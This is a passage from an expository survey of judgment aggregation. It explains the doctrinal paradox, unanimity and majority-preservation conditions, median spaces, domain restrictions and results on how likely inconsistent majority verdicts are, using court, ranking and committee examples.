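# Respect for unanimity and for consistent majorities in judgment aggregation

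## Judgments, majorities and the doctrinal paradox

Judgment aggregation is the study of how a group whose members disagree can form one position on several connected questions. Appeal courts, hiring committees and expert panels all do this. Questions are connected when the answers to some of them limit which answers to the others are consistent. For example, a committee whose criteria require a good teacher and a good researcher cannot consistently judge a candidate weak in teaching and still recommend the appointment. Economists, philosophers, legal scholars and computer scientists have studied the problem, and much of their work compares aggregation rules, which are procedures for turning the members' views into a group view.

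Two demands on such a rule seem easy to accept. If every member accepts a proposition, the group should accept it too, and if the majority verdicts on all the questions are consistent, the group should adopt them. What we must give up to meet these demands depends largely on what happens when the majority verdicts are inconsistent, which is possible even in a court of three judges.

Three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under contract law, the defendant is liable if and only if a valid contract was in force and the defendant broke it. Judge 1 thinks both conditions hold and finds the defendant liable. Judge 2 agrees that there was a valid contract but sees no breach. Judge 3 thinks the defendant did what the document forbade, but that the document was never a valid contract.

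| | Valid contract (p) | Breach (q) | Liable (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | valid | breach | liable |
| Judge 2 | valid | no breach | not liable |
| Judge 3 | not valid | breach | not liable |
| Majority | valid | breach | not liable |

Each judge's row is consistent with the law on liability, but the bottom row is not. Majorities of two to one hold that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it, and that the defendant is not liable. If the court votes only on liability, it will find the defendant not liable. If it votes on the two conditions and then applies the law to the results (premise-based voting), it will find the defendant liable, even though the judges' opinions are the same.

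The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager (1986), in *Unpacking the Court*, described the conflict with a different story. A convicted defendant appeals on two grounds, a coerced confession and discrimination in the selection of the jury. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. Each ground fails two to one, although two of the three judges would have reversed the conviction had they sat alone. This case fits the table above if p means "the confession was admissible", q means "the jury was properly selected" and r means "the conviction stands". The result of voting ground by ground struck Kornhauser and Sager as unfair to the defendant, but they also thought that a court which requires a majority for some particular ground may treat similar cases more alike.

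*The One and the Many* (1993) uses the contract case. In *The theory of judgment aggregation*, List (2009) traces the name "doctrinal paradox" to a 1992 article by Kornhauser and adds that Vacca gave a similar example in 1921. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, Poisson pointed out a problem with the same structure in 1837.

Lawyers had asked which of two voting procedures a court should use. The philosophers List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, made the more general point that people whose views are each perfectly rational can, by voting on every question and following the majority each time, reach a group position that no rational person could hold. To avoid this, a group must sometimes overrule one of its majorities, though not necessarily the one on the conclusion. The three judges could equally well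 keep the verdict "not liable" and overrule the majority on one of the two conditions. Put this way, the problem no longer depends on which propositions anyone regards as reasons and which as conclusions. List and Pettit also gave the first formal model of the problem, which later writers have refined but largely kept.

### The model

The *agenda* is the list of propositions, and their negations, on which the group must take a position. In the contract case it has six members: p, not-p, q, not-q, r and not-r. A *judgment set* is the set of propositions on the agenda that a person or the group accepts. Judge 2's judgment set is {p, not-q, not-r}.

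A judgment set is *rational* if it settles every question on the agenda and is consistent, meaning that all its propositions can be true together. In the contract case, they must also be consistent with the law, under which r is true exactly when p and q both are. Four of the eight possible combinations of answers meet this requirement. The judges hold three of them, and the fourth is {not-p, not-q, not-r}, the view that there was neither a contract nor a breach.

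A *profile* lists each member's judgment set. The three judges' rows make up one profile. Since each judge could have held any of the four rational judgment sets, 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 profiles were possible.

An *aggregation rule* is a function that maps each profile to a collective judgment set, or to several tied ones. List writes F(J₁, …, Jₙ) for the outcome of a rule F, where J₁, …, Jₙ are the judgment sets of the n members. A rule need not be fair or sensible. For example, "adopt whatever Judge 1 thinks" (a dictatorship) and "find the defendant liable on every profile" are both aggregation rules.

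The *majority set* contains all the propositions that more than half of the members accept:

M(J₁, …, Jₙ) = {s in the agenda : more than n/2 members accept s}.

For the three judges, the majority set is {p, q, not-r}, which is inconsistent. This happens on 6 of the 64 profiles, namely the one in the table and the five others in which the same judges swap judgment sets. On the remaining 58, the majority set is rational. In a group with an even number of members, votes can also tie. If Judges 1 and 2 sat without Judge 3, they would agree on p and split on q and r, so the majority set would be {p}. This set is consistent but leaves q and r undecided, and it can be completed rationally as either {p, q, r} or {p, not-q, not-r}.

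### Minimal inconsistent sets

An inconsistent set may contain propositions that have nothing to do with the contradiction. To isolate those that do, theorists look for a *minimal inconsistent set*, whose propositions cannot all be true together, though those in any proper subset can. Every proposition forms such a set with its negation. In the contract case, {not-p, r} is another, since there is no liability without a contract, and so is {not-q, r}. The only one with more than two members is {p, q, not-r}, the majority set from the table.

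The three judges' opinions show how a majority set can contain the inconsistent set {p, q, not-r}. Each judge accepts two of these propositions and rejects the third. Judge 1 accepts p and q, Judge 2 accepts p and not-r, and Judge 3 accepts q and not-r. Each proposition therefore gets two votes out of three.

The size of the largest minimal inconsistent set on an agenda will matter throughout. Two propositions that contradict each other can never both win a majority, because any two majorities share a member, who would have to accept both. Three majorities need not all share a member, so three propositions that are inconsistent only when taken together can each win one. Larger minimal inconsistent sets allow larger majorities. If such a set has k propositions, a group can divide into k equal parts, each rejecting a different proposition and accepting the rest. Every proposition then has the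 support of (k − 1)/k of the members, which is two thirds when k is 3 and nine tenths when k is 10.

The size of the minimal inconsistent set depends partly on how one formulates the problem. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, puts the law on liability on the agenda as a fourth proposition, which the judges can accept or reject like any other. Since the law could be different, p, q and not-r are now consistent on their own, and the minimal inconsistent set has four members: p, q, not-r and the law. The three judges accept the law unanimously, but the court's majority judgments are still inconsistent.

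The problem can also arise from ordinary logic alone, without a law or other special rule in the background. List gives the example of a government that has to judge three propositions: that it can afford a budget deficit; that if it can afford a deficit, it should spend more on health care; and that it should spend more on health care. A third of the ministers accept all three, a third accept only the first, and a third accept only the second. Majorities therefore accept the first two propositions and reject the third, and these three judgments form a minimal inconsistent set.

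### Rankings as judgments

The Marquis de Condorcet found in 1785 that majority preferences can form a cycle. For example, one voter may rank x above y above z, a second y above z above x, and a third z above x above y. Two voters then prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x, so whichever alternative the group picks, a majority prefers another.

This is a case of judgment aggregation if we treat a ranking as a set of judgments. The agenda consists of propositions of the form "x is better than y", one for each pair of alternatives, and their negations. In a ranking without ties, denying that x is better than y means holding that y is better than x. The rules of ranking play the role that the law played in the contract case. They mainly require transitivity, which means that if x is better than y and y is better than z, then x is better than z. Every ranking then corresponds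 to exactly one rational judgment set, and Condorcet's three voters have the following judgments.

| | x better than y | y better than z | x better than z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 (x, y, z) | yes | yes | yes |
| Voter 2 (y, z, x) | no | yes | no |
| Voter 3 (z, x, y) | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The answers are the same as those of the three judges, except that the second and third rows are swapped. The majority set is {x is better than y, y is better than z, z is better than x}, a minimal inconsistent set of size three. Endriss (2016), in *Judgment Aggregation*, makes the same translation but puts the transitivity requirement itself on the agenda, much as Mongin does with the law on liability. The majority judgments then violate transitivity even though all three voters accept it.

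The two agendas differ in some respects. In the contract case, denying one condition settles liability, and four of the eight combinations of answers are rational. With three alternatives to rank, no single comparison settles another, and six of the eight combinations are rational. In both cases, larger agendas can have larger minimal inconsistent sets. With m alternatives, a cycle through all of them is a minimal inconsistent set with m members, since removing any one comparison leaves an ordinary ranking. A legal claim with five conditions likewise has a minimal inconsistent set of six, the five conditions and the denial of liability.

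The translation concerns form only. Kornhauser and Sager insisted that judging and preferring are different acts. If one person says that meat is healthier than fish and another says the reverse, at least one of them is wrong and each has some reason to think again, whereas neither is wrong if one simply prefers meat and the other fish. A rule that suits a court may therefore not suit an election, and the model leaves that question open. List notes that "accepting" a proposition can mean believing it or wanting it to be true, and the logic of which positions are consistent is the same either way. The translation does leave out strength of preference, since a ranking records that x is above y but not by how much.

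### Conditions on a rule

Five conditions recur in the literature, most of them modelled on majority voting. *Universal domain* requires a rule to give an outcome for every profile of rational judgment sets, which in the contract case means all 64. List and Pettit thought this condition hard to dispute, because a procedure that works only when the members happen to hold certain views is not wholly satisfactory. *Collective rationality* requires every outcome, like the members' own judgment sets, to be consistent and to include a judgment on every question.

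*Anonymity* means that the outcome does not change if two members exchange judgment sets. It may depend on how many people support a proposition, but not on who they are. The condition suits equal citizens better than it suits experts of known and unequal skill. Kornhauser and Sager remarked in 1986 that if one judge were infallible, a court would do well to let that judge decide alone.

Under *independence*, the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on the members' verdicts on that proposition. Suppose Judges 2 and 3 change their minds and now deny both the contract and the breach. No judge has changed their verdict on liability, so an independent rule must give the same verdict on liability as before, even though the contract and the breach no longer have majority support. Premise-based voting violates independence because its verdict would switch from liable to not liable.

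*Neutrality* requires the group to apply the same standard to all propositions, so if exactly the same members accept two propositions, the group accepts both or neither. A court that required unanimity to find a breach but only a simple majority to find that a contract existed would violate neutrality. List and Pettit combined independence and neutrality in a single condition, systematicity.

Majority voting on each proposition satisfies universal domain, anonymity, independence and neutrality. It violates collective rationality because ties can occur when the number of members is even, and because profiles like that of the three judges can occur even when the number is odd.

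## What the two requirements say

The first requirement is that a group should accept what all its members accept, and the second is that it should adopt its majority verdicts when they are consistent. Both have several precise versions, which differ in how much agreement they require before they apply and in how they treat ties. A rule can meet one version and violate another.

### Unanimity

*Full unanimity* concerns groups in which nobody disagrees about anything. If every member holds the same judgment set J, the group must adopt J:

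F(J, …, J) = J.

In the contract case this fixes the outcome on 4 of the 64 profiles, one for each rational judgment set.

List, Egré and Dietrich (2026), in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, defend full unanimity for judgments about vague terms. They treat the different places where one could draw the line between "bald" and "not bald" as members of a group, and ask which sentences about baldness are true overall. If the same sentences are true wherever the line is drawn, they argue, it would be strange not to regard the matter as settled. They also see little to gain from giving the condition up. On the agendas they study, a rule that satisfies independence and returns a rational outcome for every profile must be either a dictatorship or a constant rule, which gives the same answer whatever the members think. Dictatorships already satisfy full unanimity, so giving it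 up would add only the constant rules.

Full unanimity does not apply if even one member dissents on one proposition. *Proposition-wise unanimity* still can, because it requires the group to accept any proposition that every member accepts, however much they disagree about the rest. If all three judges find that there was a valid contract but disagree about the breach, the court must find that there was a valid contract. All three judges agree on at least one proposition in 40 of the 64 profiles. In 12 of these, they agree that the defendant is not liable but disagree about both the contract and the breach. Endriss explains the condition in terms of representation, saying that if every judge accepts a proposition, the collective that the rule represents should accept it too.

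Proposition-wise unanimity has more effect on Mongin's version of the agenda, where a court could reject the law on liability without contradicting itself. If every judge accepts the law, the court must accept it too, which leaves it the same four positions it had when the law was a fixed constraint. Full unanimity does not require this. It would allow the court to keep all three majority verdicts (valid contract, breach, not liable) by rejecting a law that every judge accepts.

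### Majority preservation

*Majority preservation* requires the rule to return the majority set, and nothing else, whenever that set is consistent. It applies to far more profiles than full unanimity does. With three judges, the majority set always contains an answer to every question, so the condition fixes the outcome on the 58 profiles where the majority set is rational and does not restrict it on the other 6.

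Respect for consistent majorities may require the group to take a position that no member holds. Suppose three people answer three unrelated questions, and each answers yes to a different question and no to the other two. Every question gets two noes, so the group must answer no to all three, although each member thinks one of those answers is wrong.

Cariani's *Local Supermajorities* (2015) uses a weaker condition, *block preservation*, under which the group must adopt a judgment set only if more than half of the members hold exactly that set. In the contract case, this condition applies to the 40 profiles on which at least two judges hold the same set. On another 18, all three judges hold different sets but the majority set is still rational. For example, one judge may find a contract but no breach, another a breach but no contract, and the third neither. Two of the three judges then reject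 each claim, so majority preservation requires the court to find neither a contract nor a breach, but block preservation does not.

Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2013), in *Unanimity Overruled*, start from the principle that a group should follow its majorities on as many questions as possible. When the majority set is consistent, the group can follow them on every question, and any other position would go against some majority without being logically forced to. On this view, majority preservation is the same principle applied to cases where the majority set is consistent.

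The principle needs a defence. Nehring and Pivato (2018), in *Majority rule in the absence of a majority*, ask which consensus view is most plausible from an impartial standpoint, and so the best basis for a democratic decision. They hold that judgments backed by larger majorities are better supported and more plausible. This is a reason to follow majorities only where members' votes are evidence about the right answer, as one hopes they are in a court or an expert panel. Where people vote on what they want, majorities need a different defence, for example that counting each person's vote once gives every member an equal say.

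Supporters of the principle do not treat the case for it as conclusive. In their talk slides *Majority Rule*, Nehring and Pivato (2013) describe a "prima facie case" for majoritarian commitments but say it is "not clear how deep it is". Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, has no doubt that a group's decision represents its members when it matches what most of them decided, but she says that representing them involves more than majority support.

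### Ties

When tied votes leave questions open, as they did when Judges 1 and 2 sat alone, the majority set can have several *completions*, which are rational judgment sets that contain it. Lang, Pigozzi and colleagues (2018), in *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules and their properties*, give a simpler case with two unconnected propositions, p and q, and their negations. One voter holds {p, q} and the other holds {p, not-q}, so the majority set is {p} and its completions are the two voters' positions. The votes favor neither position, so majority preservation requires the rule to return both as tied outcomes. It must leave out {not-p, q} and {not-p, not-q} because they contradict p, the only proposition with a majority.

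A completion can be a position that nobody in the group holds. If Judges 2 and 3 from the contract case sat without Judge 1, they would agree only that the defendant is not liable, since Judge 2 finds a contract but no breach and Judge 3 finds a breach but no contract. The completions of the majority set {not-r} are the two judges' positions and a third, with neither a contract nor a breach. A majority-preserving rule must return all three.

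A rule that always returns a single position therefore cannot satisfy this form of majority preservation if ties are possible. One remedy is to require only that the rule choose one of the completions. Another is to set ties aside, as Nehring and colleagues do because ties are impossible when the number of voters is odd and highly unlikely when it is large.

For rules that can return several outcomes, each requirement has a strong and a weak form.

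| Requirement | Strong form | Weak form |
|---|---|---|
| Full unanimity: all members hold J | J is the only outcome | J is one of the outcomes |
| Proposition-wise unanimity: all members accept s | every outcome contains s | at least one outcome contains s |
| Majority preservation: the majority set is consistent | the outcomes are exactly its completions | all its completions are outcomes, and there may be others |

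Lang and colleagues define strong and weak forms of both proposition-wise unanimity and majority preservation, and the entries for full unanimity follow the same pattern. A name without a qualifier refers to the strong form.

The weak forms are easy to satisfy. A rule that returns every rational judgment set on every profile satisfies all three, though it is useless for making decisions. Weak proposition-wise unanimity does not imply even weak full unanimity, because different outcomes may contain different unanimous propositions. Suppose all three judges hold {not-p, not-q, not-r}, and the rule returns two tied outcomes, {not-p, q, not-r} and {p, not-q, not-r}. Each proposition that the judges accept is in at least one outcome, as the weak proposition-wise form requires, but neither outcome is the judgment set that they all hold.

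### The requirements applied to rankings

When the agenda consists of comparisons between alternatives, these conditions become familiar requirements on elections. Suppose three voters rank x above y above z, and two rank y above z above x. Majorities prefer x to y and x to z, and everyone prefers y to z. These majority preferences are transitive, so a majority-preserving rule must return the ranking x, y, z, although two of the five voters put x last. The Borda count, which gives an alternative one point each time a voter ranks another below it, would put y first with seven points to x's six.

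When rational judgment sets must be transitive, majority preservation requires the group to adopt the majority's pairwise judgments whenever they are transitive. If they contain a cycle, the requirement places no restriction on the outcome, even if the cycle involves only alternatives that have no chance of winning. This can happen with just three voters and four alternatives.

| | Ranking from best to worst |
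|---|---|
| Voter 1 | x, y, z, w |
| Voter 2 | x, z, w, y |
| Voter 3 | w, y, z, x |

Voters 1 and 2 prefer x to every other alternative, so x is a *Condorcet winner*, meaning that it beats each of them in a pairwise majority vote. But majorities also prefer y to z, z to w, and w to y. This makes the majority set inconsistent with transitivity, so a rule could put x last without violating majority preservation.

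Lang and colleagues close this gap by requiring only that some alternative beat all the others, instead of requiring transitivity. The majority set in the example is then consistent despite its cycle, because x beats y, z and w. A majority-preserving rule must return this set, so x wins. With this constraint, majority preservation implies *Condorcet consistency*, the requirement that a voting rule elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Majority preservation is slightly stronger, because the rule must also return the majority verdicts on the losing alternatives.

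For preference rankings, proposition-wise unanimity is the *Pareto principle*, which requires the group to rank x above y if every voter does. Full unanimity requires only that the group adopt a ranking if every voter has that same ranking.

### How the requirements are related

Majority preservation implies full unanimity. If all n members hold J, every proposition in J has n votes and every other proposition has none, so the majority set is J. Since J is rational, it is consistent and settles every question, so a majority-preserving rule must return J alone. By the same reasoning, majority preservation implies block preservation, and block preservation implies full unanimity.

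Proposition-wise unanimity also implies full unanimity if the group's position must be rational. If all members hold J, the group has to accept every proposition in J. Since J settles every question, accepting anything else would mean accepting some proposition together with its negation. The implication fails without the rationality requirement. A rule that always accepts every proposition on the agenda, negations included, satisfies proposition-wise unanimity but does not return J.

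Majority preservation does not imply proposition-wise unanimity. When the majority set is consistent, any proposition that everyone accepts has a majority and therefore belongs to every completion. When the majority set is inconsistent, however, majority preservation allows any outcome. For example, a court that declared the law on liability false whenever its three other majority verdicts contradicted that law would preserve every consistent majority set, but it would sometimes reject the law even though every judge accepted it.

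Such failures can also occur under ordinary procedures. Suppose a group votes on the questions one after another and accepts each majority verdict unless its earlier decisions exclude it. With an odd number of voters, this procedure satisfies majority preservation, because verdicts that are jointly consistent never exclude one another. Nehring and colleagues apply it to three equally large groups of voters who rank four alternatives, a case they trace to Moulin's 1988 textbook.

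| | Ranking from best to worst |
|---|---|
| First third | a, b, c, d |
| Second third | b, c, d, a |
| Last third | c, d, a, b |

The voters first compare d with a, then a with b, then b with c. Each time, two thirds prefer the alternative named first, so the group ranks d above a, a above b, and b above c. By transitivity it must rank d above c, but every voter prefers c to d, so the procedure violates the Pareto principle.

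Three earlier decisions together overruled the voters' unanimous verdict here. Two could not have done so, because any two majorities share a member. That voter accepts both decisions and therefore what follows from them, so the opposite verdict cannot be unanimous. Nehring and colleagues prove that sequential voting can overrule a unanimous verdict, for some profile and some order of the questions, exactly when the agenda has a minimal inconsistent set of four or more propositions.

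The implication fails in the other direction too. If the court always adopts Judge 1's judgment set, it accepts everything that all the judges accept, since Judge 1 is one of them, so this dictatorship satisfies both proposition-wise unanimity and full unanimity. But suppose Judges 2 and 3 both find a breach but no contract, while Judge 1 finds the defendant liable. The court then rejects the majority set, which is the opinion that Judges 2 and 3 share, so the dictatorship violates both block preservation and majority preservation.

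Full unanimity is the weakest of these conditions, but independence makes it stronger. List and colleagues note that, if a rule has to work for every profile, full unanimity and independence together imply proposition-wise unanimity. To see why, take a profile in which all three judges accept p but disagree about the breach:

- Judge 1 holds {p, q, r}, and Judges 2 and 3 hold {p, not-q, not-r}.
- In a second profile, all three judges hold {p, q, r}. By full unanimity, the court adopts this set and so accepts p.
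- Every judge accepts p in both profiles. By independence, the court's verdict on p must be the same in both, so it accepts p in the original profile too.

The argument works for any proposition that everyone accepts, since the profile can be compared with one in which every member holds Judge 1's judgment set. It fails without independence. For example, a court that adopts the members' judgment set when they all hold the same one, and otherwise finds neither a contract nor a breach, satisfies full unanimity but would reject p in the original profile. Majority preservation does not help here, because it conflicts with independence on every agenda where majority verdicts can be inconsistent.

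None of the requirements implies anonymity. When the majority set is consistent, majority preservation forces a rule to treat the members equally, because exchanging two members' judgment sets does not change the number of votes for each proposition. When the majority set is inconsistent, the rule may favour a particular member. For example, a court could follow the majority set if it is consistent and otherwise adopt Judge 1's opinion. On the profile from the original contract case, this court finds the defendant liable, but if Judges 1 and 2 exchange their judgment sets, it finds the defendant not liable.

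This court satisfies majority preservation. It also satisfies proposition-wise unanimity, because Judge 1's opinion includes everything on which the bench agrees. Judge 1's privilege matters on only 6 of the 64 profiles, but those are exactly the profiles on which the judges need a rule. Treating the judges equally there requires a separate condition, such as anonymity, which Dietrich and List (2026) include among the basic conditions on a good rule in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*.

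## When majority verdicts are consistent

Two majority-preserving rules can disagree only on profiles where the majority verdicts are inconsistent, such as the 6 out of 64 in the contract case. When three voters rank three alternatives, 12 of the 216 profiles are of this kind. Some agendas have no such profiles, so only one rule on them is majority-preserving.

### Agendas without conflicts

For any group with an odd number of members, three or more, the majority set is consistent on every profile if and only if no minimal inconsistent subset of the agenda contains more than two propositions.

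If no minimal inconsistent set has more than two members, the majority set is always consistent. An inconsistent majority set would have to contain either a self-contradictory proposition or an inconsistent pair. No rational person accepts a self-contradictory proposition, so no majority does. Any two majorities share at least one member, so if majorities accepted both propositions in an inconsistent pair, someone would have to accept both, which no rational person does.

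For the other direction, suppose a minimal inconsistent set has at least three propositions, including a, b and c. Suppose the group is divided into three blocs, each containing fewer than half of the people, as when five people split into blocs of two, two and one. The first bloc accepts everything in the set except a, the second everything except b, and the third everything except c. Each position is consistent, because removing any proposition makes the set consistent, and each bloc can extend its position to a rational judgment set. Two blocs accept each of a, b and c, and any two blocs form a majority. Everyone accepts the rest of the set, so the majority set contains the whole inconsistent set.

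A legal claim that requires five conditions illustrates the construction. One judge rejects only the first condition and another rejects only the second, so both find the defendant not liable. The third accepts all five and finds the defendant liable. A majority therefore accepts each condition, but a majority also rejects liability. Nehring and colleagues use three blocs divided in the same way to prove their theorem on when sequential voting can overrule a unanimous verdict.

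Groups with an even number of members differ slightly. If the largest minimal inconsistent set has three propositions, a group of four always reaches consistent majority verdicts. To accept all three propositions, the group would need three votes for each, or nine in total, but no member can accept all three, so the four members cast at most eight. A group of six can reach inconsistent verdicts if it splits into three blocs of two, each accepting a different pair of the propositions.

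When an agenda has no minimal inconsistent set with more than two members, mathematicians call its set of rational positions a *median space*, and the term can also be used for the agenda. The median of three positions contains, for each question, the answer that at least two of them share. In a median space, the median of any three rational positions is itself rational. The only connections between questions are simple implications, in which an answer to one question forces a particular answer to another.

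Majority verdicts are consistent, for example, when a group sets a single sum of money. Suppose five judges fixing damages favor 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 9,000, and vote on "at least 1,000", "at least 2,000" and so on. Three of them accept "at least 4,000" but only two accept "at least 5,000", so the majority sets the damages at 4,000, the median amount. The verdicts cannot conflict, because any judge who accepts a threshold also accepts every lower one.

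Dividing a fixed budget among three projects falls outside the class. If each of three councillors wants to give all the money to a different project, majorities vote to give each project nothing, and the budget is not allocated. Rankings also fall outside the class because of transitivity. Nehring and colleagues point out that the other rules of ranking connect only two propositions at a time. They also show that, setting ties aside, median spaces are exactly the agendas on which voting on the questions one by one gives the same result in every order.

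### Conditions on the members' views

Most agendas in which a conclusion depends jointly on two other questions are not median spaces. For these agendas, the theorem guarantees that some profile produces a conflict, but a particular group may never have such a profile. Dietrich and List (2007), in *Majority voting on restricted domains*, look for patterns of opinion that prevent conflicts.

Their most general condition is *value restriction*. A profile is value-restricted if every minimal inconsistent set with two or more members contains two propositions that no member of the group accepts together. This guarantees that the majority set is consistent. If it were inconsistent, it would contain a minimal inconsistent set, and hence two propositions that nobody accepts together. But a majority accepts each of the two, and any two majorities share a member, so some member accepts both.

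In the contract case, the only set to check is {p, q, not-r} (valid contract, breach, not liable). Each of the three judges in the original example accepts a different pair of propositions from it, so their profile is not value-restricted. A profile is value-restricted if at least one of these three judges' positions has no supporters, however many judges hold the others. For instance, if nobody thinks that there was a breach without a contract, the majority verdicts will be consistent on a bench of any size.

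Value restriction is not necessary for consistent majority verdicts. If three of five judges find the defendant liable and the other two each hold a different one of the remaining positions, all three positions have supporters, so value restriction fails. Yet majorities accept p, q and r, which are consistent. Dietrich and List also give an exact condition: majority verdicts are consistent if and only if every minimal inconsistent set contains a proposition without a majority. Checking this condition requires counting votes, whereas value restriction depends only on which combinations of views occur.

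For rankings, value restriction is equivalent to a condition that the economist Amartya Sen proposed for preferences. Among any three alternatives, there must be one that no voter ranks first of the three, one that no voter ranks second, or one that no voter ranks last. Voters who rank parties by their distance on a left-right scale satisfy this condition, because none of them puts the middle party of any three last.

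A stronger condition also identifies the group's position. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, calls a profile *unidimensionally aligned* if the members can stand in a line so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all to the left or all to the right of those who reject it. Endriss (2022), in *Computational Social Choice 2022*, gives a small example, which fits the ministers' questions about the deficit and health care:

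| | Minister 1 | Minister 2 | Minister 3 | Minister 4 | Minister 5 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| We can afford a deficit | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| If we can afford a deficit, we should spend more on health care | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| We should spend more on health care | no | no | no | no | yes | no |

The majority column is the same as Minister 3's. The supporters of any proposition fill the line from one end, so they include the middle person exactly when they are a majority. The majority judgments are therefore consistent, because they match the middle person's judgment set, which is consistent.

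With an even number of members, the majority set contains whatever the two middle members agree on. If Minister 5 leaves, Ministers 2 and 3 are in the middle and agree only that the government should not spend more on health care. The votes on the other two questions are tied.

Alignment requires the ministers to differ only along a single dimension, and they need not agree on any answer. Dietrich and List show that a weaker condition is enough for consistency. The order of the ministers may vary between minimal inconsistent sets, so a minister can stand on the left on social questions and on the right on economic ones.

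Unlike value restriction, alignment guarantees that someone holds exactly the judgments in the majority set. In the earlier example, three people answer three unrelated questions, and each says yes to a different one. Their profile is value-restricted because every minimal inconsistent set consists of a proposition and its negation. But it is not aligned, and nobody answers no to all three questions, although the majority answer to each is no.

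These restrictions also support following the majority. List proves that on aligned profiles majority voting is the only anonymous and systematic rule whose outcomes are consistent, contain all their logical consequences on the agenda, and leave only tied questions open. Dietrich and List reach a similar conclusion without assuming independence. They allow members to leave questions open, and they require consistent outcomes, anonymity and equal treatment of acceptance and rejection. Equal treatment means that if the people who accept a proposition in one profile are exactly those who do not accept it in another, the group accepts it in only one of the two. If a rule meets these requirements on a domain that includes every profile with at most two different judgment sets, it must be majority voting.

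That result supports majority voting only where majority judgments are consistent. If the domain also contains a profile with an inconsistent majority set, no rule satisfies all the conditions, so a group with an unrestricted domain cannot use the theorem to decide what to do.

### How likely conflicts are

A count of profiles gives some idea of how common conflicts are, but it treats every profile as equally likely. In *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (2002), published in 2005 as *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions*, List instead assumes that each judge holds each of the four positions in the contract case with some probability, independently of the other judges. Some of his results are below, with the probabilities of the positions in the order liable, contract only, breach only, neither.

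| Probabilities of the four positions | 3 judges | 11 judges | 101 judges | 1,001 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 9% | 22% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.26, 0.25, 0.25, 0.24 | 10% | 24% | 34% | 54% |
| 0.24, 0.27, 0.25, 0.24 | 10% | 21% | 24% | 19% |
| 0.55, 0.20, 0.20, 0.05 | 13% | 30% | 16% | under 1% |

With equal probabilities, each condition has an even chance of winning a majority, but on average only a quarter of the judges will find the defendant liable. A large court will therefore almost certainly reject liability, and about one time in four it will do so while accepting both conditions.

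The second row shows how sensitive the result is. Each judge accepts each condition with probability 0.51 and liability with probability 0.26. As the court grows, the majority becomes increasingly likely to accept each condition but reject liability, so the chance of a conflict tends to 1. In the third row, the probability of finding a breach is 0.49, so the majority becomes increasingly likely to reject the breach, and the chance of a conflict tends to 0. List proves that, in general, this chance tends to 1 if each condition has a probability above one half and liability has one below it, and tends to 0 if any of these probabilities lies on the other side of one half.

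This leaves cases where a probability is exactly one half, as in the first row. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (Liu and Xia, 2021) covers these cases for any number of conditions and any logical link between conditions and conclusion, provided that every combination of views has some positive probability. For n independent judges with the same probabilities, the chance of a conflict is zero, shrinks exponentially with n, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, or stays above some positive level. The 1/√n rate arises only if the conclusion is equivalent to a single condition or its negation, in which case conflicts come from breaking ties inconsistently.

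Liu and Xia also let the probabilities differ between judges. They imagine an adversary who assigns each judge a distribution from a fixed list, trying to make conflicts as likely as possible. If every distribution on the list gives "liable" a probability of 0.64 or 0.7, conflicts still become exponentially rare as the number of judges grows. With other lists, conflicts persist however many judges there are, even if the adversary tries to prevent them.

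### Competent judges

In List's model, a large court of moderately skilled judges can be almost certain to reach inconsistent majority verdicts, even if the judges are trying to find the truth. Suppose that the defendant really is liable, and that each judge has a 60 percent chance of being right about the contract and, independently, a 60 percent chance of being right about the breach. Majorities of a large court will almost certainly accept each condition. But each judge has only a 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 percent chance of accepting both, so a majority will almost certainly reject liability.

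If both conditions are true and judges are equally skilled on both, the conflict disappears only when their accuracy exceeds √0.5, about 71 percent. With k true conditions, the threshold is the k-th root of one half, which is 87 percent for five conditions and 93 percent for ten. If any condition is false, accuracy above one half is enough. The conflict also disappears if a judge who is right about one condition is always right about the others, so these thresholds depend heavily on the assumption that a judge's errors on different conditions are unrelated.

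List contrasts this with elections. In his model, if voters are even slightly more likely to choose the best of three options than either of the others, the chance of a Condorcet cycle tends to 0, but the same modest competence can make the doctrinal paradox almost certain. He supports the first claim with the scarcity of documented cycles, and the second with a 1990 California referendum in which fewer than 6 percent of sampled voters chose the winning combination of answers to three environmental propositions. The referendum is indirect evidence, because an inconsistency would arise only if some further verdict depended on that combination.

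Dietrich and List (2026) prove a more optimistic theorem, which covers both numerical estimates and majority voting on yes-or-no questions. In the voting case, suppose that the members judge independently given the truth, have the same probabilities of reaching each judgment, and are more likely than not to be right on every question, whatever the truth is. As the group grows, the chance that the majority is right on any given question never falls, and it tends to 1. The chance that the majority's judgments are inconsistent tends to 0, because the truth is consistent and so is a majority that is right on every question.

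The two results are compatible because Dietrich and List's 2026 theorem requires judges to be competent on every question, including the conclusion. List's judges were right 60 percent of the time about each condition but only 36 percent of the time about liability. When judges' errors on the two conditions are unrelated, the theorem therefore assumes the high accuracy that List found necessary.

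Dietrich and List call their assumptions "very unrealistic". They can relax the requirement that members have identical abilities, since the group only needs to be competent on average. Independence is harder to defend, because judges discuss cases and see the same evidence. If that evidence is a convincing forgery, most of them may be wrong for the same reason, and adding judges will only make the wrong verdict more likely.

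To allow for such cases, they let competence vary with the circumstances and require only that it tend to be good, meaning that a probability of being right any given distance above one half is at least as likely as one the same distance below. Larger groups are then still at least as accurate as smaller ones on the questions where this holds. But their accuracy approaches certainty only if the members are competent in all circumstances, and the argument for consistency fails if accuracy falls short of that.

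## Deciding each proposition separately

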